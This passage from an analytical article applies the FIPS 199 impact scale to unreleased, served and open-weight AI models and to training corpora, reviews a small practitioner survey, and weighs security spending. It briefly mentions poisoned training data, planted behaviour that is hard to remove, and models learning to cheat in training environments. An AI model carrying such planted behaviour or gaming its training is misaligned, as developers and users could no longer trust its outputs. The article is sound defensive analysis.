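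A second question, about six types of threat, produced a similar order. Respondents thought information disclosure and data tampering were the most critical. Most were least concerned about denial of service, which is an attack on availability, and elevation of privilege, in which a user gains permissions they shouldn't have. Eight respondents with experience of neural networks also chose the attack they thought most applicable to them. Five chose poisoned training data, two chose manipulated inputs, and one chose extracting information from the model.

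This is weak evidence. The respondents came from a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, and Kakkad and colleagues warn against generalising to the whole industry. Even if nine of the 12 had ranked availability last, the true share among similar professionals could be from about 43% to 95%. The questions were also about machine learning in general, where few people hold a file worth billions of dollars. Respondents who gave the same score may also have meant different things, because "concern" could mean the size of a loss, its likelihood or the lack of protection.

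### Four cases under FIPS 199

FIPS 199 addresses a narrower question, which is how much harm a loss would do if it happened. The ratings below apply its scale to four things a developer might hold. They are judgements, and each depends on a disputable premise. The scale allows "not applicable" only for confidentiality, when the information is already public.

| Case | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | What drives the result |
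|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | High | Moderate | Low | Confidentiality |
| Model served to the public | High | High | Moderate | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Widely used open-weight model | Not applicable | High | Low | Integrity |
| Training corpus | Moderate | High | Low | Integrity |

**The unreleased model.** Confidentiality is high on the premise that the model has a dangerous ability which people can't get elsewhere, so that a theft could lead to deaths. If open models could already do the same things, the theft would be a serious financial loss and the rating would fall to moderate. Integrity is moderate because no customer relies on the model yet. It rises to high once engineers use the model to write production code or training data for its successor. Availability is low because the company can keep selling its older models while engineers restore this one.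 (If every copy were gone, the company would have to repeat the training run, and both integrity and availability would deserve a higher rating.)

**The served model.** Confidentiality is high for the same reason as before. Integrity is high because millions of people act on the model's output, often without checking it. Moderate would be a reasonable rating if a competent person reviewed all the output before using it. Availability depends on how long the outage lasts. It is moderate for a few hours, which would significantly reduce the company's effectiveness, and high for several weeks, which would stop the company from performing a primary function. It would also be high if a customer's patients could die during a short outage.

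**The open-weight model.** The weights need to stay confidential only until the developer publishes them. Before then, a leak would take away the developer's option to cancel the release because of a bad test result. The integrity requirement is high because people who download a doctored file may build it into important software, and the developer can't recall their copies. For a model that only a few researchers use, a low or moderate requirement would be enough. The availability requirement is low because many people already have a copy.

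The training corpus has a high integrity requirement because anything in the data can end up in a model whose own integrity requirement is high. The requirement would fall to moderate if developers could reliably find and remove planted behaviour before release, which they currently can't. The confidentiality requirement is moderate, assuming the corpus is mostly public text with some licensed and personal material. Adding medical records or the home addresses of people in danger could make it high. The availability requirement is low if the developer has its own copy, but moderate if it would have to buy the data again from publishers who might refuse.

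Under the high water mark in FIPS 200, all four are high-impact systems, so the single rating doesn't help a developer choose between them. The separate entries are more useful, but "high" has no upper limit. A loss that kills ten people gets the same rating as one that kills ten million, so the scale can't show whether theft or tampering would be worse for the served model.

### What the next dollar buys

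The ratings also don't account for how likely a loss is or how much it would cost to prevent, which matter most to someone with a budget. Hash checks and a daily test of every filter cost almost nothing, while IFP estimates that building full-scale data centres at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, would take tens of billions of dollars and require government help.

A developer that hasn't yet taken these cheap measures should take them first, even if it believes theft would be the largest loss. They partly protect integrity and the availability of the safeguards. After that, the next improvement in integrity may require new research, whereas many of the next improvements in confidentiality are well understood but expensive.

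Some spending serves more than one requirement. IFP recommends hardening every interface to the weights against both copying and modification by a single person. A developer can pay for this without first deciding whether confidentiality or integrity matters more.

Anthropic's choices suggest that it takes both confidentiality and integrity seriously. It delayed the start of training on a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, as EconoTimes reports from the prospectus. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month to look for faults that could teach its models to cheat. The two delays may have disrupted work to very different degrees, since engineers could keep using the existing environments during the freeze. But both were far longer than any outage the company would accept, which is some evidence that it doesn't put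 availability first.

For the most expensive measures, IFP proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to deploy them all. This makes sense for specialised hardware and isolated data centres, which take years to design and build. A developer has no similar reason to postpone access reviews, hash checks or daily filter tests, because it can run them on the systems it already has.
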